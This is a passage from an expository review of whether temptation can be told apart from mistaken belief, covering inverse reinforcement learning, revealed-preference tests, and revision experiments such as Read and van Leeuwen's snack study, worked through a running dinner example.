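Mistaken or changing beliefs don't easily explain why some people give up money or convenience to remove an option from their own future, as Strotz did with his salary. A person who responds correctly to new information wants to keep takeaway available in case the train is late. A person with a false belief doesn't know it is false, so if they expect cooking to cost 6, they predict that they will cook and have no reason to pay for a restriction. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, uses this contrast to test temptation against uncertainty by putting a price on both precommitment and flexibility.

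Dasgupta and Maskin accept that their blackbird would never restrict its own later choices, and they offer an evolutionary explanation of why real animals do. A bird can see how much fruit there is and roughly when it is due, but not how likely it is to ripen early. It has therefore evolved urges that suit the average case. In a laboratory the food never comes early, so the urge to switch to the nearer portion leads the bird to a worse choice. In experiments by Rachlin and Green and by Ainslie, pigeons could peck an extra key that took away the chance to switch later. Few birds used it often at first. Most of those that later used it regularly had often switched to the smaller portion in earlier rounds, as one would expect if they had learned that following the urge got them less food.

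The story fits the pigeons well, but it makes the two explanations much less distinct. A bird that has learned the schedule but still needs the key to stop itself from switching feels a pull toward an option it avoids when choosing in advance. That pull is temptation, and uncertainty in the evolutionary past explains only where it came from. Dasgupta and Maskin themselves find it puzzling that animals didn't evolve a way to turn off the urge once they have learned better.

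Even without temptation, a false belief can make people want to restrict their own options if they see it coming. Suppose the effort of cooking is really 6, but every evening a tired look at the full sink makes it seem like 12. Someone who knows this about themselves at breakfast would give up as much as 4 to have takeaway removed. An easier remedy would be to leave a note on the fridge saying how long the dish took last time. If they read the note that evening, believe it and still order takeaway, a false belief about the effort cannot be the reason.

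## Whether a record of actions can settle the matter

Most evidence about people's choices is only a record of what they did, such as a delivery app's list of orders or a phone's location history. Whether such a record can be used to tell temptation from mistaken belief is a question of identification, meaning whether even unlimited data of this kind could single out one explanation. Researchers who build programs to learn people's preferences disagree about this. Some think a realistic model of human weakness can recover what people want from what they do, while others have proved that behaviour alone can never be enough.

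### Inferring wishes, beliefs and weaknesses together

Evans and colleagues are optimistic that a record of actions can distinguish temptation from mistaken belief. They write a program that simulates a person with given wishes, beliefs and weaknesses, then work backwards from observed actions to the settings that probably produced them. The five settings are how much the person values each outcome (U), what they believe about the world (p), how steeply they discount delay (k), how consistently they pick the best action (α), and their type (Y), which is whether they discount at all and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated.

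The simulated person scores each action by adding up the utility they expect from it, and divides anything d steps away by 1 + kd. If they don't know whether a shop is open, they average over both possibilities. They then choose each action with a probability that grows with its score:

P(action) ∝ e^(α × score)

If α is 0 they choose at random, and if it is very large they always take the action with the highest score.

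To score an action, the person must also predict what they will do afterwards, and a naive person does so without foreseeing their own change of mind. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination of settings:

P(settings | actions) ∝ P(actions | settings) × P(settings)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the settings before anyone sees the actions. Evans and colleagues treat all values within fixed limits as equally likely.

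One example uses a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice takes the shortest path toward the cafe, passes one of the donut branches on the way, and goes in. She could have reached the other branch sooner, so her path was inefficient whether she wanted donuts or vegetables. Beth goes to the cafe by a longer route that avoids the branch where Alice stopped.

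Invented figures can illustrate what these paths reveal. Suppose a donut is worth 6 on arrival, and the nearer branch is three minutes away and the second is four. The cafe meal is worth V, with its benefit coming after seven minutes by the short path or eight by the long one. Let k be 1 per minute, which is unrealistically steep but keeps the arithmetic simple. At the start, the nearer donut is worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the cafe V/8, so Alice heads for the cafe if V is above 12. A minute away from the second branch, the donut is worth 6/2 = 3 and the cafe V/5, so she stops for a donut if V is below 15. Naive temptation therefore explains her path only if V is between 12 and 15. Beth's detour requires V to be between 13.5 and 15. If V were lower, she would go straight to the nearer donuts, and if it were higher, she could trust herself on the short path.

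Ignorance can explain Alice's path more easily than temptation can. Someone who doesn't discount, and doesn't know about the nearer branch, would walk to the second branch whenever V is below 6. If every V from 0 to 30 was equally likely beforehand, ignorance fits the path over 20% of that range and temptation over 10%. The path then favours ignorance by two to one, so an observer should conclude that temptation is the more likely explanation only if they already thought it more than twice as likely as ignorance.

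Evans and colleagues compared their program's inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people rated four explanations of Alice's or Beth's path. They knew that the walker had accurate knowledge and had seen two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. In another experiment, people had neither piece of background and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's. Both the people and the program then favored false beliefs and plain preferences over temptation. Evans and colleagues' explanation is that temptation fits only a narrow range of utilities, as in the sums above. But because the experiments differed in what people knew about the walker's knowledge, whether they saw earlier walks, and how they answered, the results don't show how much each difference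 mattered.

The last experiment used three walks by one character, who ate donuts twice and reached the cafe once, by the detour. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the cafe. A program that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the cafe visit as noise. Of 50 people who judged the same walks, 54% chose the cafe. With so few people, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, twice the figure that Evans and colleagues give, so the result is compatible with guessing. Even close agreement would show only that the program matches human intuition, because nobody can check what a character on a map wanted. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

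### What a detour reveals

The detour was the most informative part of those three walks, and a count of meals would have missed it. It made the walk longer, and the walker gained only distance from the donuts. For the dinner, the equivalent would be walking home the long way to avoid the pizzeria. Alice's path is also informative because its first half shows a plan that she later dropped. Vegetables bought at lunchtime and left in the fridge would show the same thing.

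Neither clue is conclusive. Someone might also leave vegetables in the fridge because their train was late. In the second experiment, some people thought that Beth had been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed, which would mean she took the detour because she was mistaken about its opening hours.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, work out what can be proved from such choices without knowing the person's plans. They assume only that the person has one fixed ranking when making the first choice and another when making the second. The following two cases apply their conditions to the dinner.

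Suppose two roads lead home. On Monday only Market Street passes an open pizzeria, and on Tuesday only Station Road does. A person takes Station Road on Monday and Market Street on Tuesday, and cooks both times. A naive person expects to follow whatever plan they like best. Both "Station Road, then cook" and "Market Street, then cook" were possible on both days, so a naive person would have taken the same road twice. A sophisticated person who expects to give in near an open pizzeria has a reason to switch roads to avoid it.

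Now suppose that only one road passes an open grocer each day, that it is a different road on the second day, and that the person cannot cook without the grocer. On both days they take the road with the grocer, then order takeaway anyway. A sophisticated person would have known they would order takeaway whichever road they took, so they would have taken the road they liked better both times. A naive person would switch roads to pass the grocer, because each morning they plan to cook.

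This supports the hopeful view, since a few choices can rule out one type or the other without any assumption about the shape of discounting. But the tests work only if the person's tastes stay fixed and the person knows the relevant facts. The proof fails if it rained on Tuesday, or if the person wrongly thought that Station Road was closed on Monday. The first pattern also fits Gul and Pesendorfer's person, who would resist the pizza but finds resisting unpleasant.

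The tests also need several choices from different sets of options. In 2021 Blow, Browning and Crawford proposed a test that needs only one series of purchases from each household, made over several periods at known prices. They checked whether the series could satisfy the equations that describe a sophisticated person's best choice. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that this test is too lenient, because any spending pattern passes if prices fall over time in a certain way.

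### When the record shows only the timing

Many records show only when somebody finished a task. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show that a rush just before the deadline is not a sign of present bias, although it looks like procrastination and some researchers have treated it as evidence of that bias. In their model, the burden of doing the task varies randomly from day to day, so even someone with no present bias (a β of 1) may sensibly wait for a convenient day. As the deadline approaches, fewer such days remain, and the chance of doing the task rises whatever the person's β.

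They also prove that any rising pattern fits any β, for sophisticated and fully naive people alike, if the analyst doesn't know how the costs vary. On the last day, for example, someone with a β of 0.5 who faces a later penalty of 10 will do the task if it costs less than 5. Someone with a β of 1 who finds every task twice as unpleasant will do it on the same occasions. Matching their behavior on earlier days requires a subtler adjustment to the costs, but one always exists.

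Heidhues and Strack give the example of a parking fine due within thirty days. They compare a person with no present bias (a β of 1) to a sophisticated person with a β of 0.8 and a somewhat different spread of costs. On any given day, the two people's chances of paying differ by less than 0.5%. In another example, they simulate a person with no present bias and estimate β from the exact probabilities of finishing on each of five days. If the analyst wrongly assumes a normal distribution of payoffs, the estimate is about 0.82. With the extreme value distribution, which economists often use because it simplifies the calculations, the estimate is about 0.56, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the person faced strong temptation.

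Even a series of deadlines may not provide enough evidence to identify present bias. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, tried deadlines on days 20, 40 and 60, with a further penalty for missing each one. After they adjusted the costs, people with a β of 0.8 behaved so much like people with a β of 1 that it would be hard to tell them apart in real data. They also considered people who forget the task on some days. Forgetting is easier to detect in theory, because it can produce patterns that no spread of costs would, but they doubt that it would be easier in practice.

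Heidhues and Strack find that it helps to know what the person would pay each day to have somebody else take over the task. The chance to keep waiting for a convenient day quickly loses value as the days run out, but present bias slows the decline. In their example, an analyst can learn almost nothing about β from five days of such answers, but can determine it from twenty if δ is already known.

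### Every wish fits some way of planning

These results still assume that people pursue what they want in one of a few recognisable ways. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. The observer then tries to split this behaviour into what the person wants and a "planner", a rule that turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases.

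The split is never unique. Here are five ways to account for someone who plans to cook and then orders takeaway:

| What the person wants | How they turn wishes into actions |
|---|---|
| Home cooking, on the whole | Sensibly, but with too much weight on the present |
| At each moment, to do exactly what they do | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine |
| At each moment, not to do what they do | By always choosing the worst option |
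| To avoid home cooking, on the whole | By the exact reverse of the method in the top row |

All five predict the same behaviour in every situation. Any set of wishes is compatible with the observed behaviour, because one possible planner ignores wishes and simply produces that behaviour.

Scientists usually deal with such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they argue that this favours the wrong rows. Any explanation must contain enough information to produce the behaviour, and a few short commands can construct the three middle rows from that behaviour. The middle rows can therefore never be much longer than the shortest explanation. The bottom row needs only two more minus signs than the top one. The top row is probably longer than the middle three, because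 it must specify how strongly each bias acts and when, though Mindermann and Armstrong present this as a conjecture.

One objection is that the argument would also count against using simplicity to choose between theories in physics, where it works well, because anyone can add two minus signs that cancel out to a physical theory. But physicists want predictions, and both versions of the theory give the same ones. An assistant has to decide what to bring about, and if it accepted the bottom row, it would try to stop the person from cooking. Another objection is that the shortest description of somebody's behaviour may well include their actual wishes and biases. If so, the top row is about as short as the middle three, but simplicity still gives no reason to choose it over them.

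Mindermann and Armstrong say that their result is "no reason for despair". People judge each other's wishes and weaknesses all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions, beliefs about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The donut program also contains such assumptions, since it considers people who plan well, naively or with foresight, but nobody who always chooses the worst option. The proof shows that the program's answers depend partly on which kinds of people it considers, but not that those answers are wrong.

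### Assumptions that help and assumptions that mislead

Economists have long made assumptions of this kind. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews them alongside inverse reinforcement learning, computer scientists' name for inferring goals from behaviour. Even for a fully rational person, there are more unknowns than observations. With three possible situations and two actions, the paper's formula gives 22 unknown numbers for the person's discounting, rewards and beliefs, but the record supplies only three choice probabilities.

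The usual remedy is to assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Analysts can then estimate those probabilities from what happens in the world, treat them as people's beliefs, and use the choices to learn about rewards. For the dinner, this would rule out a mistake about the recipe before anyone looked at the data. Analysts can also assume what people want and infer their beliefs, where that is plausible. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumes servers want to win the game, and infers what they believe about their chances from the direction of their serves.

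A model's good fit to the record doesn't show that its assumptions are right. An analyst could set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, and the model would reproduce the record perfectly. In that model, how much the person likes takeaway would exactly match how often they order it. The error might appear only when circumstances changed, for example if the person moved next door to a grocer.

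In an essay on models that leave out the real cause, Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last day. After six days, a program that allows only for random noise assigns a very high probability to the person not caring about the paper. When the person writes it, the program attributes the whole episode to noise, and its estimate of whether they care ends up close to where it started. A program that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to the person not caring.

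Leaving out beliefs causes errors too. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, a program that assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they wanted a walk. A program can also be wrong about what the person is able to do, and so mistake a broken oven for a dislike of cooking. Accurate predictions may hide such errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A program that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time, and one that identifies the goal but makes a few small errors could easily score lower.

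Newer programs can infer goals and beliefs in richer settings than a map of donut shops. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), a language model estimates how likely each action would be for someone with a given goal and belief. The program in *AutoToM* (2025) proposes its own model of the person and keeps adjusting it, but assumes the person acts rationally within that model. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), every departure from the best action depends on a single number, much like α. A program built this way doesn't represent present bias separately, so it can explain a broken dinner plan only as a change in belief, a change in goal or noise.

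A choice can also reflect other people's wishes. Someone who orders curry because a tired partner asked for it reveals very little about their own wish to cook. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) reports that when people act together, a model has to include their relationship to explain what observers infer about goals and costs.

Language models might supply some of the normative assumptions that Mindermann and Armstrong call for. The models learn from human writing, which includes many accounts of people giving in to temptation and regretting it, so their estimates of what a person would do may already allow for weakness of will. That would be useful, but an assumption in a language model is harder to inspect than a β in an equation.

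### What further data can add

Watching the same person under different conditions can also narrow the possibilities. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can reveal the person's rewards, up to a constant. But the proof requires the analyst to know how the person plans. Without that knowledge, no number of environments can distinguish the five explanations in the table, because all five predict the same actions in every environment.

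The simplest further step is to ask the person what they wanted. An answer is also behaviour, though, and someone who always chose the worst option would give a misleading one. Mindermann and Armstrong also point out that people's judgements of their own values change with details as small as the order of the questions. Still, if we make the modest assumption that what people calmly say they want is usually close to what they do want, we can dismiss the bottom two rows of the table. We still can't separate temptation from mistaken belief, because the person who gave in and the person who misread the recipe can both truthfully say that they wanted to cook.

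Even under the stronger assumption that the analyst knows exactly how the person discounts and whether they are naive, a record of actions may not be enough, as *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows. In its example, buying a gym membership has a value of −1, exercising one step later has a value of −16, and the benefit a step after that has a value of 30. If a value t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A naive person buys the membership but doesn't exercise, a sophisticated person never buys it, and a "resolute" person, who sticks to the original plan, buys it and exercises.

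Anyone who knows a person's utilities can infer the person's type from their actions. Skalse and Abate prove that inferring utilities from behaviour fails in nearly every environment, even with unlimited data. Different utilities can lead to the same behaviour under the person's actual discounting but to different best choices under another discount function. An observer therefore cannot work out what the person would do without their present bias.

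In the dinner example, suppose an observer knows that the person's β is 0.5 and has learned from many evenings that cooking is worth −1 to them at seven. The benefit of 10 and effort of 6 used earlier give that value, but so do a benefit of 1 and an effort of 1.5. With β set to 1, cooking is worth 4 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, so only the first person would be better off if somebody helped them cook.

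A record of what the person chose in the morning would tell the two apart, because cooking is worth 2 to one in advance and −0.25 to the other. Revision designs use this idea by recording a choice in advance and letting the person choose again later. But if the observer doesn't already know β, a morning value of 2 and an evening value of −1 would also fit a β of 0.25, with a benefit of 12 and an effort of 4. They would also fit someone with no present bias whose estimate of the effort rose by 3 during the day.

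## Preference reversals as an option draws near

In the best-known study with a revision design, *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered a week later. People could ask for fruit, or for a chocolate bar, crisps or nuts. When the researchers returned with all the snacks, they said they had no record of anyone's first choice and let everyone choose again.

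About half the employees chose fruit in advance, but fewer than one in five took it on the day. The switching was one-sided, as present bias predicts. About 70 of the 99 people who had planned on fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit.

The study also varied hunger. Some people made their first choice just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, and each person received the snack at one of those two times. The last column below is approximate because it comes from the rates at which people switched.

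| State when choosing in advance | State on the day | Chose fruit in advance | Took fruit on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 8% |
| Full | Hungry | 44% | 12% |
| Hungry | Full | 56% | 17% |
| Full | Full | 74% | 30% |

Some of the advance choices look like forecasting errors. Among people who would be full on the day, 74% of those who were full when they chose picked fruit, but only 56% of those who were hungry did. Their present hunger affected their choice for the following week, as projection bias predicts.

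The top and bottom rows are harder to explain this way. These people were in the same state both times, so Read and van Leeuwen argue that they could tell what they would want by noticing what they wanted already. Yet among those who were full both times, the share taking fruit fell from 74% to 30%. The researchers compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. The drop is good evidence that people weren't just mispredicting their hunger, but other things also change from week to week. Someone can be full after lunch on both days and want sugar on only one of them, after a bad night's sleep.

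### How consistent people could produce the same figures

Strack and Taubinsky reply that people with no temptation and no false beliefs could have behaved in much the same way. In their example, people feel gorged on one day in five and want something light, so fruit is better by 5. On the other four days the unhealthy snack is better by 1. For someone who doesn't yet know which kind of day it will be, the average advantage of the unhealthy snack is

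0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2

so they should choose fruit. Suppose that 38% of people are in this position and the other 62% already know how they will feel. In advance, all of the first group and a fifth of the second choose fruit, which makes 50%. On the day, only the 20% who feel gorged take it. About 30% of people have switched from fruit to the unhealthy snack, and nobody has switched the other way.

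The example works because an advance choice depends on how often people may prefer each option and how strongly, whereas the share who take fruit on the day depends only on how often they prefer it. Suppose, similarly, that cooking dinner is worth 1 less than takeaway to someone on four evenings out of five, and 9 more on the fifth, when they are restless and enjoy cooking. On average, cooking is worth (9 − 4)/5 = 1 more. If they had to decide at breakfast, they would choose to cook. If they could decide at seven in the evening, they would order takeaway on 80% of evenings, and would be right to do so each time.

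If asked at breakfast, though, this person would predict that they would probably order rather than cook. Read and van Leeuwen recorded choices but not predictions, so nobody can check whether the employees who asked for fruit also expected to want it.

Strack and Taubinsky prove that an explanation of this kind is nearly always available. Their main theorem covers single-peaked preferences, where options can be ordered along a line, such as hours of work, and the person likes them less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. Preferences between just two options are always single-peaked. When preferences are single-peaked, a complete record of the advance ranking contradicts accurate, consistent choice only if the person ranks some pair of options one way in advance and the opposite way every time later.

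An example with two options shows why. Suppose someone who chose cooking in advance prefers it at seven on only one evening in a hundred. An analyst can assume that cooking is better by 100 on that evening and worse by 1 on the other 99, so its average advantage is just above zero. More data of the same kind would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the analyst knows exactly how often the person would make each later choice. Strack and Taubinsky know of no revision study that found a reversal that strict.

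Because their standard of consistency also requires correct expectations, the theorem makes mistaken belief as hard to prove from revisions as temptation.

This does not make the consistent explanation likely, because that explanation needs the rare, intense feelings to favour the less tempting option each time. In most studies, whether of food, entertainment or work, people revise their choices toward whatever is more immediately gratifying. Strack and Taubinsky doubt that this is a coincidence and say researchers should still learn from it, carefully. One study's revisions may prove very little, but a pattern across such different activities is evidence for temptation or some other systematic bias.

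### One set of choices, many values of β

Many revision studies also try to measure how strong present bias is. In an influential experiment, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had people divide tedious tasks between two dates, first in advance and then again when the earlier date arrived. Strack and Taubinsky constructed an example with similar figures. In advance, a person assigns half of the work to the first date. When that date comes, they choose to do only 45% of the work that day, on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

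The burden of the work varies from day to day, for instance because the person is tired or busy. An estimate of how tempted the person is therefore depends on what they learn about the two burdens between making the first choice and the second. It also depends on how quickly extra work becomes more unpleasant. In the table below, the cost of doing an amount x of work is proportional to x² in one column and x³ in the other.

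| What the person learns between the two choices | β if cost rises with x² | β if cost rises with x³ |
|---|---|---|
| Both burdens, which are unrelated | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Only the burden on the first date | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Only the burden on the second date | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| The first burden, where a bad first date predicts a milder problem on the second | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| The first burden, where a bad first date predicts a worse problem on the second | 1.53 | 8.17 |

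Every figure fits the same choices exactly. Researchers have usually made the assumption in the top row, often without spelling it out.

The differences arise because a few terrible days pull up the average burden, so a typical day is easier than average. A person who learns only the first burden will usually find it lighter than expected. Without present bias, they would usually do more than half of the work right away. Because they actually do less, the model can fit their choice only with a strong present bias. If they learn only the second burden, the later work usually turns out lighter than expected. Postponing some of the work then makes sense, and the model needs little or no present bias.

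A β of 8.17 would mean that a person minds future work eight times as much as work today. That isn't credible, and an analyst could reasonably reject the assumptions that lead to it. But the assumptions in the first three rows are not strange, and they give values of β from 0.41 (severe temptation) to 1.11 (a slight bias in favour of the future).

The real experiment leaves a similar uncertainty. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that if the burdens on both dates can vary, the choices in Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger's study fit any β from 0.66 to 1.12, even with the most extreme fifth of the individual estimates excluded.

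Day-to-day variation also seems to matter a lot. If revisions mainly reflected a fixed β, the same people would revise by similar amounts each time. In the effort experiment, stable differences between people explain at most 2% of the variation in revisions. In a study of food choices by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2019), such differences explain 4% to 11%. Changing circumstances could account for most of the rest, although a person's temptation may also be stronger on some days than on others.

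### Putting a price on the options

A researcher can learn more by measuring how strongly a person prefers an option, as well as which option they prefer. Strack and Taubinsky show that time inconsistency becomes identifiable when preferences can be "priced out", meaning expressed in units of something whose value to the person stays the same between the two dates. Money that arrives some weeks later is a good candidate, since being hungry today does not change what a dollar next month is worth.

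Suppose that a week ahead, somebody would give up 1 dollar of this later money to get fruit instead of the unhealthy snack. On the day, there is an 80% chance that they would pay 1 dollar to get the unhealthy snack instead, and a 20% chance that they would pay 5 dollars for the fruit. The average value of the fruit on the day is

0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.20 dollars

If the person had correct expectations and consistent preferences, the advance price would equal this average. It is five times as high, so the person has wrong expectations, inconsistent preferences, or both. The choices alone could not have shown this, because the person still prefers fruit one day in five.

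Pricing the running example in later money shows both the method's strength and its limit. In the morning, the tempted person values cooking at 2, and at seven they value it at −1. Their β of 0.5 halves the value of later money, so these values become prices of 4 and −2.

| Person | Price of cooking in the morning | Price at seven | Average price at seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted (β = 0.5) | 4 | −2 every evening | −2 |
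| Cost estimate rises from 6 to 12 | 4 | −2 every evening | −2 |
| Train is late one evening in five | 4 | 5.5 on four evenings, −2 on the fifth | 4 |

The person with the unreliable train passes the test, since their average at seven equals their morning price. The other two fail by the same amount, because a mistaken forecast at breakfast breaks the equality just as present bias does. Pricing can therefore rule out accurate, consistent choice, but it cannot separate temptation from false belief. Self-control that is unpleasant to exert, as Gul and Pesendorfer describe, could also make someone fail, because Strack and Taubinsky leave it out of their model.

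The method also requires that nothing changes how much the person values the money. That is plausible for a few dollars due next month, but it would fail for a large payment if the person's finances changed between the two dates. Work due in a year could replace money, because people seldom learn anything in a week that changes how unpleasant they expect that work to be. Strack and Taubinsky think some recent studies come close to meeting the conditions, including one by Augenblick and Rabin (2019) on how much unpleasant work people will do for later pay.

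### Plans that change in both directions

In many experiments on discounting, participants make all their choices on a single day. They choose between 100 dollars now and 110 in a week, and between the same amounts with both payments four weeks later. If someone would wait for the 110 dollars only in the second case, researchers often infer that this person will switch to the 100 dollars once the four weeks have passed.

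Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, shows that this inference needs an extra assumption. A person has stationary preferences if adding the same delay to two dated payments doesn't change which one they choose. They are time-consistent if their ranking of the two payments doesn't change as the dates approach. Stationarity guarantees consistency only if the person is also time-invariant, meaning that in four weeks they will choose between a payment "now" and one "next week" as they would today. Any two of these properties imply the third.

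Halevy measured all three in an experiment in weekly economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia, where students could collect later payments without an extra trip. They chose between 100 dollars and amounts from 99 to 110 dollars paid a week later, for both pairs of dates. Four weeks later, they chose again for the second pair. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 48% made exactly the same choices for that pair both times. If a shift of one dollar counts as no change, the figure is 60%.

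The one-day test gave the wrong result for many of these students. Fifteen of them looked inconsistent on the first day but kept to their plans, as would the person Sozou describes, who comes to trust a payment as its date approaches. Another 25 had stationary preferences on the first day but later changed their minds.

Of the 61 students whose choices changed, 37 became less patient and 24 more patient, a split that could easily be due to chance. Eighteen of the 37 had refused at least once to wait a week even for ten dollars more. Halevy suggests that students like these may have been short of cash, in which case they changed their minds because their circumstances had changed. The results are strong evidence against relying on one-day tests, but like other results about money, they are weaker evidence about temptation involving food or effort.

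In *Choice Reversal without Temptation*, Casari and Dragone (2015) used annoying noise instead of money. Students in Bologna had to listen to 20 minutes of it in one of three sessions held two weeks apart. They ranked the sessions at the start and, if they had not yet heard the noise, ranked the remaining two at the second session. If discounting were the only influence, everyone would want the noise as late as possible, with or without present bias, and nobody would change their mind.

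About two thirds of the 161 students who completed the experiment wanted to hear the noise at once. Only 7% gave the ranking that discounting predicts. Among the 90 who did not hear it in the first session, 51% made choices that conflicted in some way, and 22% reversed their ranking of the last two sessions when the second session came. Of the 114 students who could bid for the right to change their ranking later, 38% offered money for it. Casari and Dragone conclude that uncertainty probably plays a substantial part. Casari had earlier favoured changing preferences over uncertainty as the explanation in *Pre-commitment and Flexibility in a Time Decision Experiment*, because many participants in that experiment chose to commit themselves.

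The noise experiment leaves more room for temptation than its title suggests. Of the 20 students who reversed their ranking of the last two sessions, 13 had planned to hear the noise in the second session and then wanted to put it off. Someone who dreads the noise might sensibly plan to get it over with, and then give in to the wish to avoid it that day. But present bias cannot explain the other seven, who had planned to wait until the last session and then wanted to hear the unpleasant noise immediately.

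Reversals toward patience also occur with rewards. *An Investigation of Time Inconsistency* (Sayman and Öncüler 2009) describes four studies in which some people preferred a smaller, earlier reward while both rewards were in the future, but decided to wait for the larger one once the smaller one was available. This was more likely when the delays were no longer than about a week. A dinner planned at breakfast is less than a day away, so a researcher studying dinners should count reversals in both directions.

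### When the immediate outcome is certain

The usual way of running a revision design may weaken the temptation it is meant to measure. Participants make many choices, and the experimenter then carries out one at random. When participants choose between working now and working later, they know that this choice will probably not count.

In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2024) asked online workers on a Monday to divide tedious counting tasks between that Wednesday and the following one. On the first Wednesday, the workers chose again. Four groups faced different odds that a given choice made that day would take effect.

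| Chance that the Wednesday choice takes effect | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.01 |
| 20% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.58 |

When a choice had a one in ten chance of counting, which is typical of such experiments, there was no sign of present bias. When the choice was certain to count, people treated work today as 1.7 times as bad as later work. With only 180 workers, the difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, but the difference between the first and the last is too large to be.

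Strack and Taubinsky's criticism applies to each of these estimates, since the workers' Wednesdays may have turned out busier or quieter than expected. It applies much less to the difference between groups, because the odds should have had no effect on how busy anyone was. The experiment is therefore better evidence for temptation than a single estimate of β. But the difference could also be due to people thinking less carefully about a choice that will probably not count, and repeating what they said on Monday.

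Either way, the finding may help explain why estimates of β from effort experiments tend to be close to 1. Reddinger cites a meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) that puts the average β for effort between 0.90 and 0.99. In the dinner example, the finding means that a hypothetical question at seven o'clock, or a choice with a small chance of taking effect, could fail to reveal a strong temptation.

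Even a short delay can have a similar effect. In *How Soon Is Now?*, Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2016) estimated β for money at 0.90 to 0.92 when people received the same-day payment immediately after the session. When they had to wait until later that day, the present bias disappeared. If the pull fades that fast, a takeaway that arrives in an hour may tempt people less than leftovers they can eat at once, and part of its appeal at seven must be that they don't have to start cooking.

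### What makes a reversal informative

To learn from the dinner reversals, a researcher should first hold the facts fixed. They could tell the person at breakfast and again at seven how long the recipe takes, and leave out the evenings when the train was late. Read and van Leeuwen did this for hunger by comparing people who were equally hungry on both dates.

When the facts are fixed, even the date someone finishes a task can be revealing. Heidhues and Strack showed that finishing dates are consistent with any β if the effort required varies in ways an observer can't see. Freeman (2021), in *Revealing Naïveté and Sophistication from Procrastination and Preproperation*, instead compares when the same person finishes a task as the set of available dates changes. Suppose cleaning the oven takes 4 units of effort on Monday, 6 on Tuesday, 10 on Wednesday and 16 on Thursday, and the person has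 a β of 0.5 and must clean it by the last available date.

If only Monday and Thursday are available, a naive person does the cleaning on Monday, because a cost of 4 now is less than Thursday's cost of 16, which counts as only 8. If Tuesday and Wednesday are also available, they put it off on Monday because they expect to do it on Tuesday, when the cost of 6 counts as only 3. On Tuesday they put it off until Wednesday for the same reason, and on Wednesday until Thursday. A consistent person who prefers Monday to Thursday would never switch to Thursday because two other days became available.

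A sophisticated person can make the opposite change. If only Tuesday and Wednesday are possible, they wait until Wednesday, because half of 10 is less than 6. If Thursday becomes available too, they foresee that on Wednesday they would put the job off again, so they do it on Tuesday, a day earlier than they would have without the extra option. These patterns are informative only if the effort on each day is the same in both situations and the person knows it. A surprise visit from a friend on Monday evening could cause the naive person's delay without any present bias.

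Researchers need repeated observations because a single reversal fits every explanation and because estimating an average price takes many observations. In the snack example, the prices on the day are either 5 dollars for fruit or 1 dollar against it, with a standard deviation of 2.40 dollars. To separate an average of 0.20 dollars from the advance price of 1 dollar by two standard errors, a researcher would need about 36 independent days. Using 36 different people instead would require assuming that they all had similar tastes and faced similar uncertainty.

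Finally, if temptation is the cause, the reversal should happen when the effort or pleasure becomes immediate. Suppose the researcher asks for the price of cooking at breakfast, at five and at seven. If the extra discount applies to everything except what happens immediately, the tempted person answers 4, 4 and −2. Someone who reads the recipe properly at lunchtime answers 4, −2 and −2, which shows that the approach of the evening did not cause the reversal. If they first read it at seven, their answers would match the tempted person's, but they would have answered −2 from the start if the researcher had told them the correct cooking time at breakfast.

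Present bias may also build up more gradually than β allows. Reddinger cites work by Augenblick (2018) on unpleasant tasks, which suggests that the bias fades gradually as the task gets further away, and that most of it is gone at two days. By breakfast, the effort of cooking that evening may already count for more than it did at the weekend, so it would be safer to ask for the first price several days ahead.

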